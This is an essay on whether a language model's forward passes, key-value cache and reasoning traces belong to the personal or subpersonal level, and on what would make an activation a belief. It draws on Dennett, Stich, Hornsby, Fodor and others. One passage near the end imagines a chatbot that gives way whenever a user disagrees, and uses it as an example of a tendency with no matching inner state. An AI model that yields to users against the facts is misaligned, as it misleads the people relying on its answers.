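# The personal and subpersonal levels applied to a language model's forward passes and reasoning traces

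## What forward passes and reasoning traces are, and what the two levels are

Philosophers of mind and cognitive scientists describe a thinking creature at two levels. A personal-level description is about the whole person, such as "she took an umbrella because she believed it would rain." At the subpersonal level, they describe the parts and mechanisms inside her, such as how her visual system computes depth from small differences between the images in her two eyes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced the distinction in 1969 to describe human beings and their brains.

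The distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels has a new application in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers with access to a model can record the numbers it computes, and some look in them for beliefs, desires and intentions. It is not obvious which of the two levels they are studying. A model computes in short, separate runs, and recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, so one might look for their thinking in at least two places. Much of the argument depends on what a single run does and how much of it remains when the next one begins.

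### From a question to one token

When a user asks a model "What is 17 times 24?", a program first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. This question might become six tokens. The network then looks up a vector, which is a list of thousands of numbers, for each token. The vector for "17" starts out the same in every sentence, and the network's layers then refine it based on the tokens before it.

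Most current language models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 80. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) illustrates the process with the words "Michael Jordan plays". Attention carries information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", where the perceptron layers combine the two names and add what the network has learned about the athlete. A further attention step carries the result to the position of "plays", where the network predicts "basketball".

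Attention is a weighted average. For each token, the layer computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update a token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including it, divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in a key, and turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight its value gets in the update.

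Activations are the numbers that the layers produce for a particular input. Weights are the matrices that produce them, which are fixed by training and are the same for every input. A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to the end of the stack. There, the network converts the last token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities, which are its only output. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model in the strict sense is just this function from a sequence of tokens to a distribution over the next one, and that it does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system such as a chatbot.

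A forward pass only scores the candidate tokens, and a separate step, sampling, chooses one. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the usual method. The program divides each score u by a number β, the temperature, and gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(u/β). If only two candidates matter, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of about 73 per cent at a temperature of 1, 88 per cent at 0.5 and 62 per cent at 2. The program then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding unlikely tokens by keeping only the k most probable ones (top-k) or the smallest set whose probabilities together exceed some threshold (top-p). The same forward pass can therefore lead to different words on different occasions.

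### From one token to a reasoning trace

The program appends the new token to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the program draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. The model generates a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in the same way. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that developers put the most advanced models through an extra stage of training that teaches them to produce such a trace before answering. For the sum above, the trace might begin by splitting 24 into 20 and 4.

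That sum needs only a short trace, but suppose a harder question for which the model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning. The first pass processes the whole prompt in parallel and yields the first token of the trace (*PrefillShare*, 2026), and each further pass yields one more. The trace therefore takes 2,000 passes, one over the prompt and 1,999 after it, and the answer takes more. Beckmann and Butlin instead count one pass for every token the network processes, including those in the prompt, which would make 2,005 for a six-token prompt. An engineering shortcut called speculative decoding reduces the number of passes by having a small draft model propose several tokens, which the full model checks in a single pass. If the full model accepted four proposals each time and added one token of its own, it would need about 400 passes to produce the trace. None of this changes which earlier tokens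 each prediction depends on, but "one token, one pass" describes only the standard procedure.

The weights, the text and the key-value cache all persist from one forward pass to the next. The weights do not change during ordinary use. The cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the network needs when it processes a new one. Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so these keys and values do not change as the text grows, and the software can store them for reuse. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) gives a cache size of about 557 megabytes for a context of some 3,800 tokens in Qwen3-4B, a small model with 36 layers. At that rate, our 2,000-token trace adds nearly 300 megabytes to the cache, while its text takes up perhaps ten kilobytes.

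The standard procedure discards the queries, the probabilities and the residual-stream vectors after each forward pass, except for what the cached keys and values preserve of those vectors. If "First" had a 30 per cent chance and was sampled, the next pass receives "First" but no direct record of the odds. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes this division by treating the cache as the memory of the whole sequence and the last layer's output as a summary of the current step only.

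Layer 10 of a new pass can use the keys and values that layer 10 computed in earlier passes, but not anything that layer 70 computed. A result that first appears in a late layer can reach the early layers only if it influences the sampled token, which the network then processes from the first layer. A single pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. Writing down intermediate results lifts that limit, and Millière and Buckner report that models with traces can solve serial, many-step problems that no single pass could.

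Philosophers disagree about how much continuity this provides. Jonathan Birch argued in 2025 that only the transcript and the shared weights link one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for any lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he has overlooked the cache. In Llama 3 70B, by their count, the prediction at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers. They also cite an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet. Activity representing the closing word "rabbit" appeared before the model had begun the line. If another model took over halfway through the line, it would receive the words so far but not that plan, and might finish on a different rhyme.

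The example is a good one, but it doesn't show that Birch's inventory leaves out an independent ingredient, because the text and weights together determine the cache. When a conversation moves to a new server, operators usually discard the cache and rebuild it from the text, and Beckmann and Butlin themselves accept that the same model then arrives at almost exactly the same numbers. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) makes the related claim that the cache holds no information beyond what was in the residual stream. But Birch underrates how much of what shapes the next word is missing from the text alone.

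### A person doing sums

A person can also work out 17 times 24. She multiplies 17 by 20, keeps the 340 in mind, multiplies 17 by 4, adds the 68 and gets 408. This is a description at the personal level because she is the one who multiplies and remembers, and who has made a mistake if the answer is wrong.

In 1974 the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed a model of working memory that describes what goes on inside her as she calculates. The model has separate components. A phonological loop stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, which might be how "three hundred and forty" stays available while she deals with the 4. A visuo-spatial sketchpad handles images, such as digits in columns, and a central executive coordinates the two and separates relevant information from irrelevant. Psychologists have since divided the components further, for example splitting the loop into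 a store and a rehearsal process. These descriptions are at the subpersonal level. Psychologists describe the loop as rehearsing a sound, without attributing to it any beliefs about 17 and 24. Their description is compatible with hers, because hers gives what she did and why it made sense, while theirs explains how she was able to do it.

Some philosophers reserve the word "person" for rational agents who can be held responsible, which would exclude infants, animals and machines from the personal level by definition. Most cognitive scientists use the word to mean only the whole individual or system, and in that sense we can at least ask whether a language model has a personal level.

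Writers on language models seldom use the terms "personal" and "subpersonal", but Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) do so in a footnote to *How LLMs Might Think*. They note that seeing involves inference, because the light reaching the eyes is compatible with many arrangements of objects, but that the early visual system makes these inferences, not the person. Similarly, if a model has a capacity that requires inference, such as playing chess, it does not follow that the model itself infers anything.

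If the working-memory case carried over to a language model, the forward passes would correspond to the loop and the sketchpad, and the trace to the person thinking aloud. Either half of this extrapolation may be wrong. Millière and Buckner warn that a trace, though it reads like someone's reasoning, may not be reliable evidence of reasoning. Many philosophers also understand reasoning as something a subject does when she revises her beliefs in light of others that she takes as reasons, so a trace would be reasoning in that sense only if there were a subject with beliefs. Calling the passes subpersonal presupposes a whole of which they are parts. In the human case, that whole is the person. With a language model, it could be the weights in general, the model as it runs in one conversation, or the persona, meaning the character (usually a helpful assistant) that the text presents as its speaker.

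### Brief activations and lasting weights

People hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is in France. Philosophers call this a standing belief. They call a belief occurrent while the person has it in mind, as when a friend asks where Paris is. Gottlieb and colleagues count both occurrent judgements and standing beliefs as thoughts, so on their usage someone searching for a model's thoughts could look for either.

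Occurrent beliefs correspond loosely to a model's activations, which are brief, and standing beliefs to its weights, which last. The basketball example fits this well. What the network has learned about Michael Jordan stays in its weights through millions of conversations about other things, and a corresponding pattern of activation appears only when his name comes up. But the weights also determine what the network would compute for sums it has never been given, and a woman who has never multiplied 17 by 24 does not already believe that the result is 408 merely because she could work it out. Shanahan is willing to speak of the knowledge encoded in a bare model but thinks it misleading to speak of its beliefs, because the bare model is entirely passive.

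The cache makes matters harder. Suppose that a user mentions early in a conversation that she is allergic to nuts, and the model leaves them out of a recipe forty messages later. The weights contain nothing about her, and of the activations from the pass that first processed her message, only the keys and values remain, stored in the cache. If the model believed in the meantime that she has an allergy, the belief lasted longer than any one pass but existed only in this conversation. An operator can also delete the cache and recompute it from the transcript, which has no exact counterpart in human memory.

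### Two questions

Some of what a forward pass computes may be a belief, or all of it may be processing that only helps to produce one. The philosopher Stephen Stich proposed tests for telling the two apart in humans, but it is an open question whether they work for a neural network. Whether a pass computes beliefs also depends on what a belief is. Representationalists hold that believing something means having an inner state with the right content and causal role, so for them activations are an obvious place to look. Interpretationists hold that it means behaving in ways that the belief makes best sense of, and a single pass involves hardly any behavior. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that representations partly drive what models do, and treats whether models have beliefs as a further, higher-level question. One could accept his argument and place all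 of those representations at the subpersonal level.

The other question is what a researcher has found when she trains a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input, and it correctly predicts whether the sentence given to the model is true. Millière and Buckner stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and that she would have to alter the activations and watch the output to learn whether the network uses it. Even if the network does use it, the probe's results would be the same whether she had found one of the model's beliefs or a component of the mechanism underlying one. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) suspect that work matching internal representations to beliefs and desires is often done at the wrong level of analysis, and they want to ground it in behaviour instead.

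## Philosophical arguments about where the personal level ends

### Dennett's example of pain

Dennett drew the distinction between the personal and subpersonal levels in *Content and Consciousness* (1969), using pain as his example. When a woman touches a hot pan and snatches her hand away, we can explain this by saying that her hand hurt and she wanted the pain to stop. Dennett thought that explanations in terms of the person end at about this point. To learn more, we have to talk about her nerves, which carry signals from the hand and send others to the muscles, making the arm withdraw. The word "pain" has no place in that account. Dennett concluded that it makes no sense to ask which event in her brain is the pain, and he even said that "pain" does not refer to anything.

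He was rejecting an assumption, common to dualists and many of their opponents, that "pain" must name some item inside the person. Dualists take this item to be non-physical, and physicalists take it to be a state of the brain. He was not denying that people suffer. As Hornsby explains in *Personal and Sub-Personal* (2000), the idea was already implicit in Gilbert Ryle and Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that philosophers often look for inner machinery to answer questions that are really about people.

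In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett changed his account, describing subpersonal theories as ones that divide a person into subsystems and explain what the whole person does by how those subsystems interact. Some psychologists had worked this way since about 1960, breaking a capacity such as depth perception into simpler capacities and assigning each to its own subsystem. Drayson (2012), in *The uses and abuses of the personal/subpersonal distinction*, reads Dennett's 1969 book as a defence of these psychologists' method. Dänzer (2023), in *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, objects that in 1969 Dennett rejected talk of subsystems that believe or infer things, and accepted only that events in the nervous system could have content. The history matters because in the 1969 sense of "subpersonal", turning to the mechanisms means giving up on explaining what the person did, while in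 the 1978 sense it is a way of explaining it.

### Explanations that give reasons

Hornsby thinks Dennett's original view was right. Suppose you get on a bus because you think it goes to Westminster. If you had thought a different bus went there, you would have got on that one. This explanation shows why your action made sense, given what you thought and wanted. Hornsby holds that no account of events in your brain could do the same. John McDowell likewise holds that beliefs and desires belong in explanations that make something intelligible by showing that it is roughly as it rationally ought to be. Drayson, in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, traces this idea to Wilfrid Sellars, who contrasted a "space of reasons" with the domain of causal laws.

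Hornsby argues that a person's reasons drop out of the account when we turn from the person to her neurons. One might object that scientists often explain the same thing twice, and that neuroscientists might do so for beliefs. For example, the gas laws relate the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and kinetic theory explains why those laws hold by describing the molecules. Hornsby answers that explanations of gases are impersonal at both levels. Neither the gas nor its molecules have reasons, so turning to the molecules leaves none out.

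Hornsby supports this with an argument about Descartes, who thought that the soul moves the body by moving a gland in the middle of the brain. When someone waves, her soul wants to move her hand, not the gland. If the soul moves the hand directly, it has something like telekinesis. If it moves the hand by means of the gland, it must know how glands affect hands, but people can wave without knowing this. Replacing the soul with a small piece of brain doesn't help, because that piece would also have to act at a distance or know how to work the hand. Hornsby concludes that only the whole person moves her hand, and that the right answer to "How does she do it?" is that she just can.

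Physicalists will reply, as she acknowledges, that they never said a piece of brain tries to do anything. On their view, it causes the movement without knowing how, as a thermostat turns on a boiler. Her argument shows that a description of the pieces leaves out the agent, but it may not show that the agent's trying is anything more than what the pieces do together. A description of a single molecule leaves out temperature, but temperature is still a matter of how the molecules move. Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether giving reasons is a fundamentally different kind of explanation, which was the point in dispute.

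On Hornsby's view, cognitive scientists can still find out which features of the brain make it possible for people to recognise faces, calculate and understand speech. McDowell distinguishes what enables a fact about a person from what constitutes it. A working visual cortex enables someone to see that her bus has arrived, but on his view her seeing it does not consist in activity in her visual cortex.

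If lower-level accounts need not repeat the explanations we give of persons, then a brain need not contain structures that match its owner's thoughts one by one. Hornsby draws this conclusion about connectionist models, the forerunners of today's neural networks, and argues that they do not undermine our ordinary view of ourselves as thinkers. By the same reasoning, finding nothing that resembles a belief in a language model's activations would not show that the model has no beliefs.

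Hornsby does not think that computers have beliefs, however, even though her word processor acts as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop. By the late 1970s, Dennett had come to hold that we ascribe beliefs to anything whose behaviour we can usefully predict by treating it as rational, and that the word "belief" has the same sense whether we apply it to a person, a chess computer or a thermostat. Hornsby replies that with persons we use a full range of psychological concepts, most of which don't apply to a thermostat. A chatbot that can discuss its plans and apologise for its mistakes is a harder case than a word processor, because many more of those concepts at least seem to apply to it. But Hornsby also describes persons as sentient and rational animals, so fluent conversation would probably not be enough for her.

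### Ascribing thought to parts

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker accused neuroscientists of the mereological fallacy, the mistake of applying to a part a description that fits only the whole. Drayson gives the example of water, which is wet although its hydrogen and oxygen atoms are not. Bennett and Hacker think neuroscientists make this mistake when they write that the brain believes or decides something. They argue that such sentences are senseless, not merely false, because psychological words apply only to whole living animals. They were following Wittgenstein, who wrote that only a living human being, or something that resembles one, can see or be blind, or be conscious or unconscious.

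Dennett replied in 2007 that some parts of the brain do resemble a human being in the relevant way. He called it a surprising empirical fact that they engage in processes very much like guessing, deciding and jumping to conclusions, and he argued that the similarity justifies extending the ordinary words to cover them. This seems reasonable as long as the words imply less in their extended use. We can say that the visual system guesses where an edge is without supposing that it has opinions about edges or could regret a bad guess. Bennett and Hacker could accept this usage and still insist that a guess in this weaker sense is no evidence of belief.

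A separate worry is regress. If we explain how a person understands English by supposing that something inside her understands English, we have explained nothing. The psychologist Fred Attneave pointed out in 1961 that the regress stops if each inner agent is less capable than the one it helps to explain. Dennett illustrated the idea with an AI researcher who wants a computer to understand questions. She divides the task into recognising that something is a question, telling subjects from predicates and ignoring irrelevant parsings, then divides these tasks again until each is obviously mechanical. A transformer's basic operations are mechanical, since its layers only multiply, add and apply simple functions. But nobody designed it by dividing up the task, so researchers have to work out after training whether it has intermediate stages that fit such descriptions.

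The objection to attributing beliefs to parts of a system applies to sentences such as "layer 40 believes that Paris is in France." The sentence "the model believes that Paris is in France" avoids this objection because it is about the whole system, but Bennett and Hacker would still reject it because a model is not a living animal.

### Stich's three examples

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) asked what separates beliefs from the states that help to cause them but are not themselves beliefs. He called these states subdoxastic, from *doxa*, the Greek word for "belief". He began with cases he thought were obvious.

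Stich's first case is grammar. English speakers can tell that "the cat sat on the mat" is grammatical and that "cat the mat on sat" is not, but few could say how they know. Presumably they judge this using stored information about English grammar. A speaker believes that the first sentence is grammatical, but Stich finds it intuitively clear that she does not believe the stored information.

Another case comes from the psychologist Béla Julesz, who filled a 100-by-100 grid with random black and white dots and showed one copy to each eye. When the copies were identical, people saw no depth. When he shifted part of one copy sideways, that part seemed to stand in front of the rest if he had moved it towards the nose, and behind the rest if he had moved it towards the ear. Because the dots were random, the displacement was the only clue to depth. Some state in the visual system must register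 the displacement, but viewers are aware only of the depth.

In experiments, E. H. Hess showed men two nearly identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched picture but could not explain why, and most could not point to any difference between the two. Something in them had detected the larger pupils and influenced their judgement.

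### Access and inferential integration

Stich thinks we deny that these states are beliefs because they lack two features, the first of which is access. If a normal, cooperative adult believes something and we ask her whether it is true, she will generally say yes. She can usually also tell us that she believes it, which is a separate ability, since toddlers can often agree with a statement but not answer "Do you believe that?" Even if she is paralysed or wants to mislead us, the question will generally bring the belief to mind. Stich allows for unconscious beliefs of the kind psychoanalysts describe, provided some mechanism is blocking access the person would otherwise have. Nobody has this kind of access to the displacement in Julesz's images.

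The pupils are a harder case, because some of Hess's subjects might have noticed the difference if he had asked about it. Similarly, a woman thinking about something else will recall her mother's maiden name if asked. Stich answers that she believed all along that this was her mother's name, whereas a question about the pupils would lead the men to form a new belief. He defends this answer by appealing to his other mark, inferential integration.

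Beliefs combine freely with one another. Suppose you believe that if a certain grammatical rule is part of English, then Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule is part of English, you are likely to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. But if you have no opinion about the rule, and your language system stores it and uses it every time you hear a sentence, you won't draw any conclusion about Chomsky. The stored rule can do little except help you understand speech and judge sentences.

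Beliefs also have many more possible sources. You could come to believe that a dot on your left retina is slightly out of line with its counterpart on the right because a trustworthy scientist told you so, or because you read it off an instrument. But being told this won't produce the state in your visual system that registers the displacement. A state is a belief in Stich's sense only if many other beliefs can produce it and it can contribute to many different conclusions. The state that registered the enlarged pupils doesn't meet these conditions. Even if one of Hess's subjects also believed that the woman's earlobes looked larger in the retouched picture, he would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features had grown.

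Stich says that subdoxastic states can represent things. On his account, a state represents a fact if it resembles the belief in that fact in some interesting way, such as in its usual causes or in some of the inferences it supports. This resemblance comes in degrees, and how much we require depends on our purposes. If we extend this to language models, a probe that distinguishes true sentences from false ones may be detecting a state that resembles a belief in its causes. That state could still be as isolated from the rest of the model's processing as the visual system's record of displacement is from a person's beliefs.

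### Harman and Smithies against the two marks

Gilbert Harman argued in 1973 that people infer how far away objects are from cues such as overlap and texture, and that this inference begins with the stimulation of the retina. He thought we have some reason to call these stimulations beliefs, because the perceiver uses them as one uses beliefs in inference. Stich accepts that perception may involve inference "all the way down", which he regards as an empirical question, but he rejects Harman's principle that only beliefs can take part in inference. If we called retinal stimulations beliefs, he says, we would need a new word for the states that we can report and combine freely, because those states would still differ from the rest. Likewise, showing that a language model computes one thing from another would be enough to show that its states are beliefs only if Harman's principle were true.

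The philosopher Declan Smithies accepts Stich's division but thinks access alone explains it. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, on The Brains Blog, he starts from the fact that beliefs can be irrational. Believing both a rule and its negation is irrational, but believing that English lacks a rule your language system uses is not. Smithies argues that beliefs are subject to standards of rationality because they dispose us to make conscious judgements, and he returns to the Chomsky example to distinguish this disposition from integration.

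Smithies considers two cases. In the first, you consciously judge that the rule is part of English whenever you consider it, and you believe that if it is, Chomsky is mistaken, but you never draw the conclusion. Smithies says that you are being irrational, so you must believe the rule even though it is not integrated with your other beliefs. In the second, the stored rule disposes you to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but when you ask yourself whether the rule is part of English, you have no inclination to say that it is. Smithies says that this would be irrational too, because you would be drawing a conclusion from something you are not prepared to accept. He concludes that the stored rule is not a belief, however many inferences it supports.

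Smithies's verdict on the second case is open to doubt. If the rule affected all your conclusions about English in the way a belief would, an interpretationist could say that you believe it without realising. Smithies may be right that your conclusions would be unjustified, but that matters less to a psychologist who wants to predict them. Smithies is asking which states are open to rational criticism, whereas Stich was asking which boundary psychologists need. Two people could disagree about whether a language model has beliefs only because they are asking these different questions.

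They would also need different evidence. Smithies requires conscious judgement and says that an unconscious creature could have at best "z-liefs", which are not subject to rational standards. If he is right, evidence about a model's inferences could not show that it has beliefs without some reason to think that it is conscious.

### Explanations, statements and states

Drayson thinks that Dennett's distinction, unlike Stich's, separates kinds of explanation rather than kinds of state. We can explain why a window broke when it did by citing the stone that someone threw, or why it shattered as it did by describing the structure of the glass. She calls explanations that cite earlier events horizontal, and explanations that cite a thing's parts vertical. Personal explanations are horizontal explanations of what people do, in terms of beliefs, desires and so on. Subpersonal explanations are vertical,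 and explain people's capacities by dividing those capacities among subsystems.

Explanations of different kinds can refer to the same state. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to stand in a computational relation to an inner representation. If so, when we say that someone took an umbrella because she believed it would rain, we are referring to a state that also appears in a computational theory of her mind. Drayson concludes that on this view there is no difference between personal and subpersonal states. Some computational states still correspond to beliefs while others do not, but Drayson thinks we should use Stich's terms for that distinction because it is his.

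Dänzer agrees that the distinction applies to descriptions of the mind and not to the states they describe, but thinks Drayson has drawn it in the wrong place. For example, Paul can identify flying mammals because he knows what bats look like and that they are the only flying mammals. This explanation is surely personal, but the knowledge it cites is not an earlier event. Many subpersonal explanations also do cite earlier events, as when linguists explain how one process in a listener's mind leads to another.

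Dänzer therefore starts with statements. A statement is personal if it is transparently about someone's mental states or intentional actions, and subpersonal if it is transparently about their parts or internal organisation. "Transparently" means that anyone who fully understands the statement can see what it is about. "Paul believes that snow is white" is personal. "There is an internal state of Paul with the content that snow is white, and it plays the role of a belief" is subpersonal. Some functionalists think both statements describe the same fact, and they may be right, but nobody could tell this just by understanding the words. An advantage of this definition is that people who disagree about what beliefs are can all use it. It also makes "Paul has a tear in his right calf muscle" subpersonal, an odd result that Dänzer accepts to keep the definition simple.

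Westfall, in *Constructing Persons*, defends a distinction between personal and subpersonal states, since even if all beliefs are computational states, not all computational states need be beliefs. Stich's terms are too narrow to draw this distinction, because people also have pains, moods, skills and character traits, and it makes little sense to ask whether someone's extroversion is inferentially integrated with her beliefs. Westfall proposes that a state is personal if it belongs to a kind recognised in folk psychology, our everyday ways of understanding one another. Being personal is thus more like being money, which depends on how people think, than like being water. The boundary can also move. If people come to explain one another's behaviour by "implicit attitudes", a category psychologists introduced, those attitudes become personal states.

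Westfall's account implies that belief is one of the kinds of state that are personal, but it leaves open whether any particular state of a language model is a belief. People already explain what chatbots do by what they "think" and "want", but on this account that isn't enough to show that the models have personal states.

The philosopher Robert Rupert denies that cognitive science needs a personal level. Cognitive scientists explain behaviour by modelling the states and processes that contribute to it, and he thinks this work does not require a separate level of facts about the person. Someone who agreed with him could still ask what a given activation contributes to a model's behaviour, but would have no reason to ask which level it belongs to.

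### From "subpersonal" to "not a belief"

None of these works is about language models, but their vocabulary suggests a quick argument about them:

1. Activations are subpersonal.
2. Beliefs are personal.
3. Therefore, no activation is a belief.

Both premises sound plausible. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what "subpersonal" means.

Many philosophers use "subpersonal state" to mean what Stich meant by "subdoxastic". In that sense, the conclusion follows, but the first premise assumes it. To support the premise independently, we would need to apply a test such as Stich's to particular states. A model produces a vast number of activations for every token, and we have no reason to expect the same result for all of them. If Fodor is right about humans, some brain states are beliefs and others only register things like displacement, although neurons are responsible for both. Similarly,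 we can learn little about which activations, if any, are beliefs from the fact that they are all numbers in a forward pass.

"Subpersonal" can also cover every state that appears in a theory of a system's parts. The first premise is then clearly true, but the conclusion no longer follows, because a belief could be one of those states. Drayson found a published argument that switches between these two senses. José Bermúdez described Fodor's theory as a hypothesis about subpersonal architecture, which is correct in this broad sense. He then cited Stich for the claim that subpersonal states are cut off from conscious evaluation, which is true only in the narrow sense, and concluded that Fodor could not explain how people evaluate their own thinking. Someone would make the same mistake about a language model by calling its activations subpersonal because they are parts of a mechanism, and then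 concluding that they are isolated in the way Stich's examples are.

If the levels sort explanations or statements, as Drayson and Dänzer think, the premises have to change. "The activations at layer 40 have such-and-such values" is a subpersonal statement. "The model believes that the user is allergic to nuts" is a personal one, if we allow a model to take the place of a person. The statements differ, but both could describe the same state, just as the two statements about Paul could. The distinction alone doesn't settle whether they do. To settle that, a researcher would also need an account of what beliefs are and evidence about what the activations do.

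Hornsby and McDowell would accept the conclusion. They think it is a mistake to identify a person's beliefs with states of her brain, and would presumably say the same of a model's activations. But this doesn't distinguish models from people, since no pattern of firing neurons is a belief either. On this view, if people have beliefs and models don't, it must be because the whole model lacks something that the whole person has. Hornsby's remarks about sentient and rational animals suggest what that might be, but they have nothing to do with activations being subpersonal.

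We should be equally careful about placing the reasoning trace at the personal level. Philosophers such as Keith Frankish treat deliberate reasoning as something a person does, but the sentence "she is allergic to nuts" in a trace describes a user, not the mental states of whoever wrote it.

### Marks of belief and what they would require of a model

The table lists the marks of the personal level that these philosophers propose or discuss, and what each would require of a language model. Dennett distinguished a subsystem's access to information from a person's, so one layer using another's output is not enough to count as reporting a state.

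| Mark | Who discusses it | What a model would need |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying information | Stich, who thinks it can be enough for representation but not for belief | A state that reliably varies with some fact, such as whether a sentence is true |
| Computational role | Fodor | An inner representation that guides what the model does in the way that beliefs guide action |
| Use in inference | Harman | A state from which the network works out something further, even if it has no other use |
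| Inferential integration | Stich | A state that many kinds of evidence can produce, and that combines with almost any other belief to yield new conclusions |
| Access for report | Stich | An ability to affirm the content when someone asks, and to say that it believes it, unless something interferes |
| Conscious access | Smithies, on The Brains Blog | A state that disposes the model to make conscious judgements |
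| A place in explanations that give reasons | Hornsby and McDowell | No particular inner state; the model as a whole would have to be a rational agent that acts for reasons |

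## Philosophical arguments about belief in a language model

### A single pass under two theories of belief

The user who told a chatbot about her nut allergy might later ask it for a dessert recipe. In the forward pass that scores possible next ingredients, some pattern of activation would represent her allergy and lower the score of "almonds". Whether that pattern could be a belief depends on what beliefs are.

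On a representationalist view, such as Jerry Fodor's or Fred Dretske's, a pattern of activations could be an occurrent belief that lasts a fraction of a second, provided it has the right content and causal role. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) also look for a model's mental states in its activations. They hypothesize that activations can refer to things in the world and be true or false.

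A single pass can't show that the pattern has the right role, though. A belief about the allergy should also lead the model to warn the woman about marzipan, to say yes if she asks whether it remembers her allergy, and to allow nuts again if she explains that the cake is for someone else. At most one of these happens in any one pass. Whether the pattern is a belief depends on the effects it would have given other inputs, much as whether a piece of metal is a key depends on which locks it would open. So even for a representationalist, an activation can be a belief only because of how the network around it is organised.

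Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, look at the system's behaviour instead. Goldstein and Levinstein quote Robert Stalnaker's version of the view, which defines beliefs and desires together. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it and your other beliefs were true. The output of one pass is very little evidence of such dispositions. If a model gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is", it may believe that Paris is the capital, or it may have no beliefs and just be continuing a common phrase. An interpretationist would decide between these by looking at what the model does with many other inputs, such as a request to plan a visit to the French parliament.

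A philosopher who attributes beliefs only to the whole system can still say that the model has a standing belief during a forward pass, as a sleeping person does. But that belief is a fact about how the whole system behaves and would behave, and no particular activation has to match it.

### Dennett's chess program

Dennett gave a well-known example of a belief with no matching inner state in a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, reprinted in *Brainstorms*. The designer of a chess program had told him that the problem with a rival program was that it thought it should get its queen out early. The remark helped to predict how the program would play, since an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The program explicitly represented many things, but none of them meant "I should get my queen out early," and the habit emerged from everything else the program did.

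Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) by distinguishing the rules a machine follows from the data it works on. A machine can follow a rule without representing it. If a chess program never consults a rule about queens, it does not have the thought that it should get its queen out, and a representationalist has no reason to expect a state with that content. But the program does compute over the positions of the pieces, so it must represent them. Fodor's theory requires a representation wherever a thought takes part in a causal process, but not for every true description of how a machine tends to behave.

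One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples, the representation of the board in Othello-GPT, is a state of the kind Fodor had in mind. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this small language model on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a powerful enough probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. To rule this out, researchers have to edit the activations and check whether the model's next move is legal on the altered board. If it is, the model is computing over the position, as Fodor's theory requires.

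Many of the things we say about chatbots are more like the remark about the queen. Suppose a chatbot gives way whenever a user disagrees with it, and we say it thinks the customer is always right. That description could predict its behavior well even if no activation has that content. An interpretationist could count it as one of the model's beliefs, whereas Fodor would say it only describes a tendency. If a researcher searched the activations for this belief and found nothing, only someone who agreed with Fodor would have to conclude that the model lacked it.

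### Action and stability

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models have inner representations according to all the leading theories they survey. A model's activations carry information about the world, affect what the model writes and support reasoning. Some also share the structure of what they represent. For example, the relations among a model's representations of colours mirror the relations among the colours themselves. Training selects states that help the model predict, roughly as evolution selects useful traits. But beliefs also have to guide action, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on that point inconclusive.

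One objection is that a system that only produces text can hardly be said to act. They reply that someone who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires, and that engineers have already connected language models to robot arms. They also cite experiments by Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. After playing the second role, an early version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous offers in the first. The GPT-4 version did not change its offers, but it asked for less as the second player if it had already been the first. These changes look a little like taking the other player's position into account. They could also be an effect of having the earlier game in the text, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

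Coding agents, which are language models connected to tools such as editors and web browsers, provide better evidence. In the 2026 version of their paper, Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents can break a large task into parts, write code, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. It is natural to say that such an agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it. They list three complications: a user sets the agent's goals, the agent starts each session without memories of the last, and its behaviour may come from competing influences instead of a coherent set of desires. The first seems the least serious, because a builder who follows someone else's plans still has beliefs about the house. The third is more troubling for an interpretationist, because on that view beliefs are supposed to make sense of a system's behaviour as a whole.

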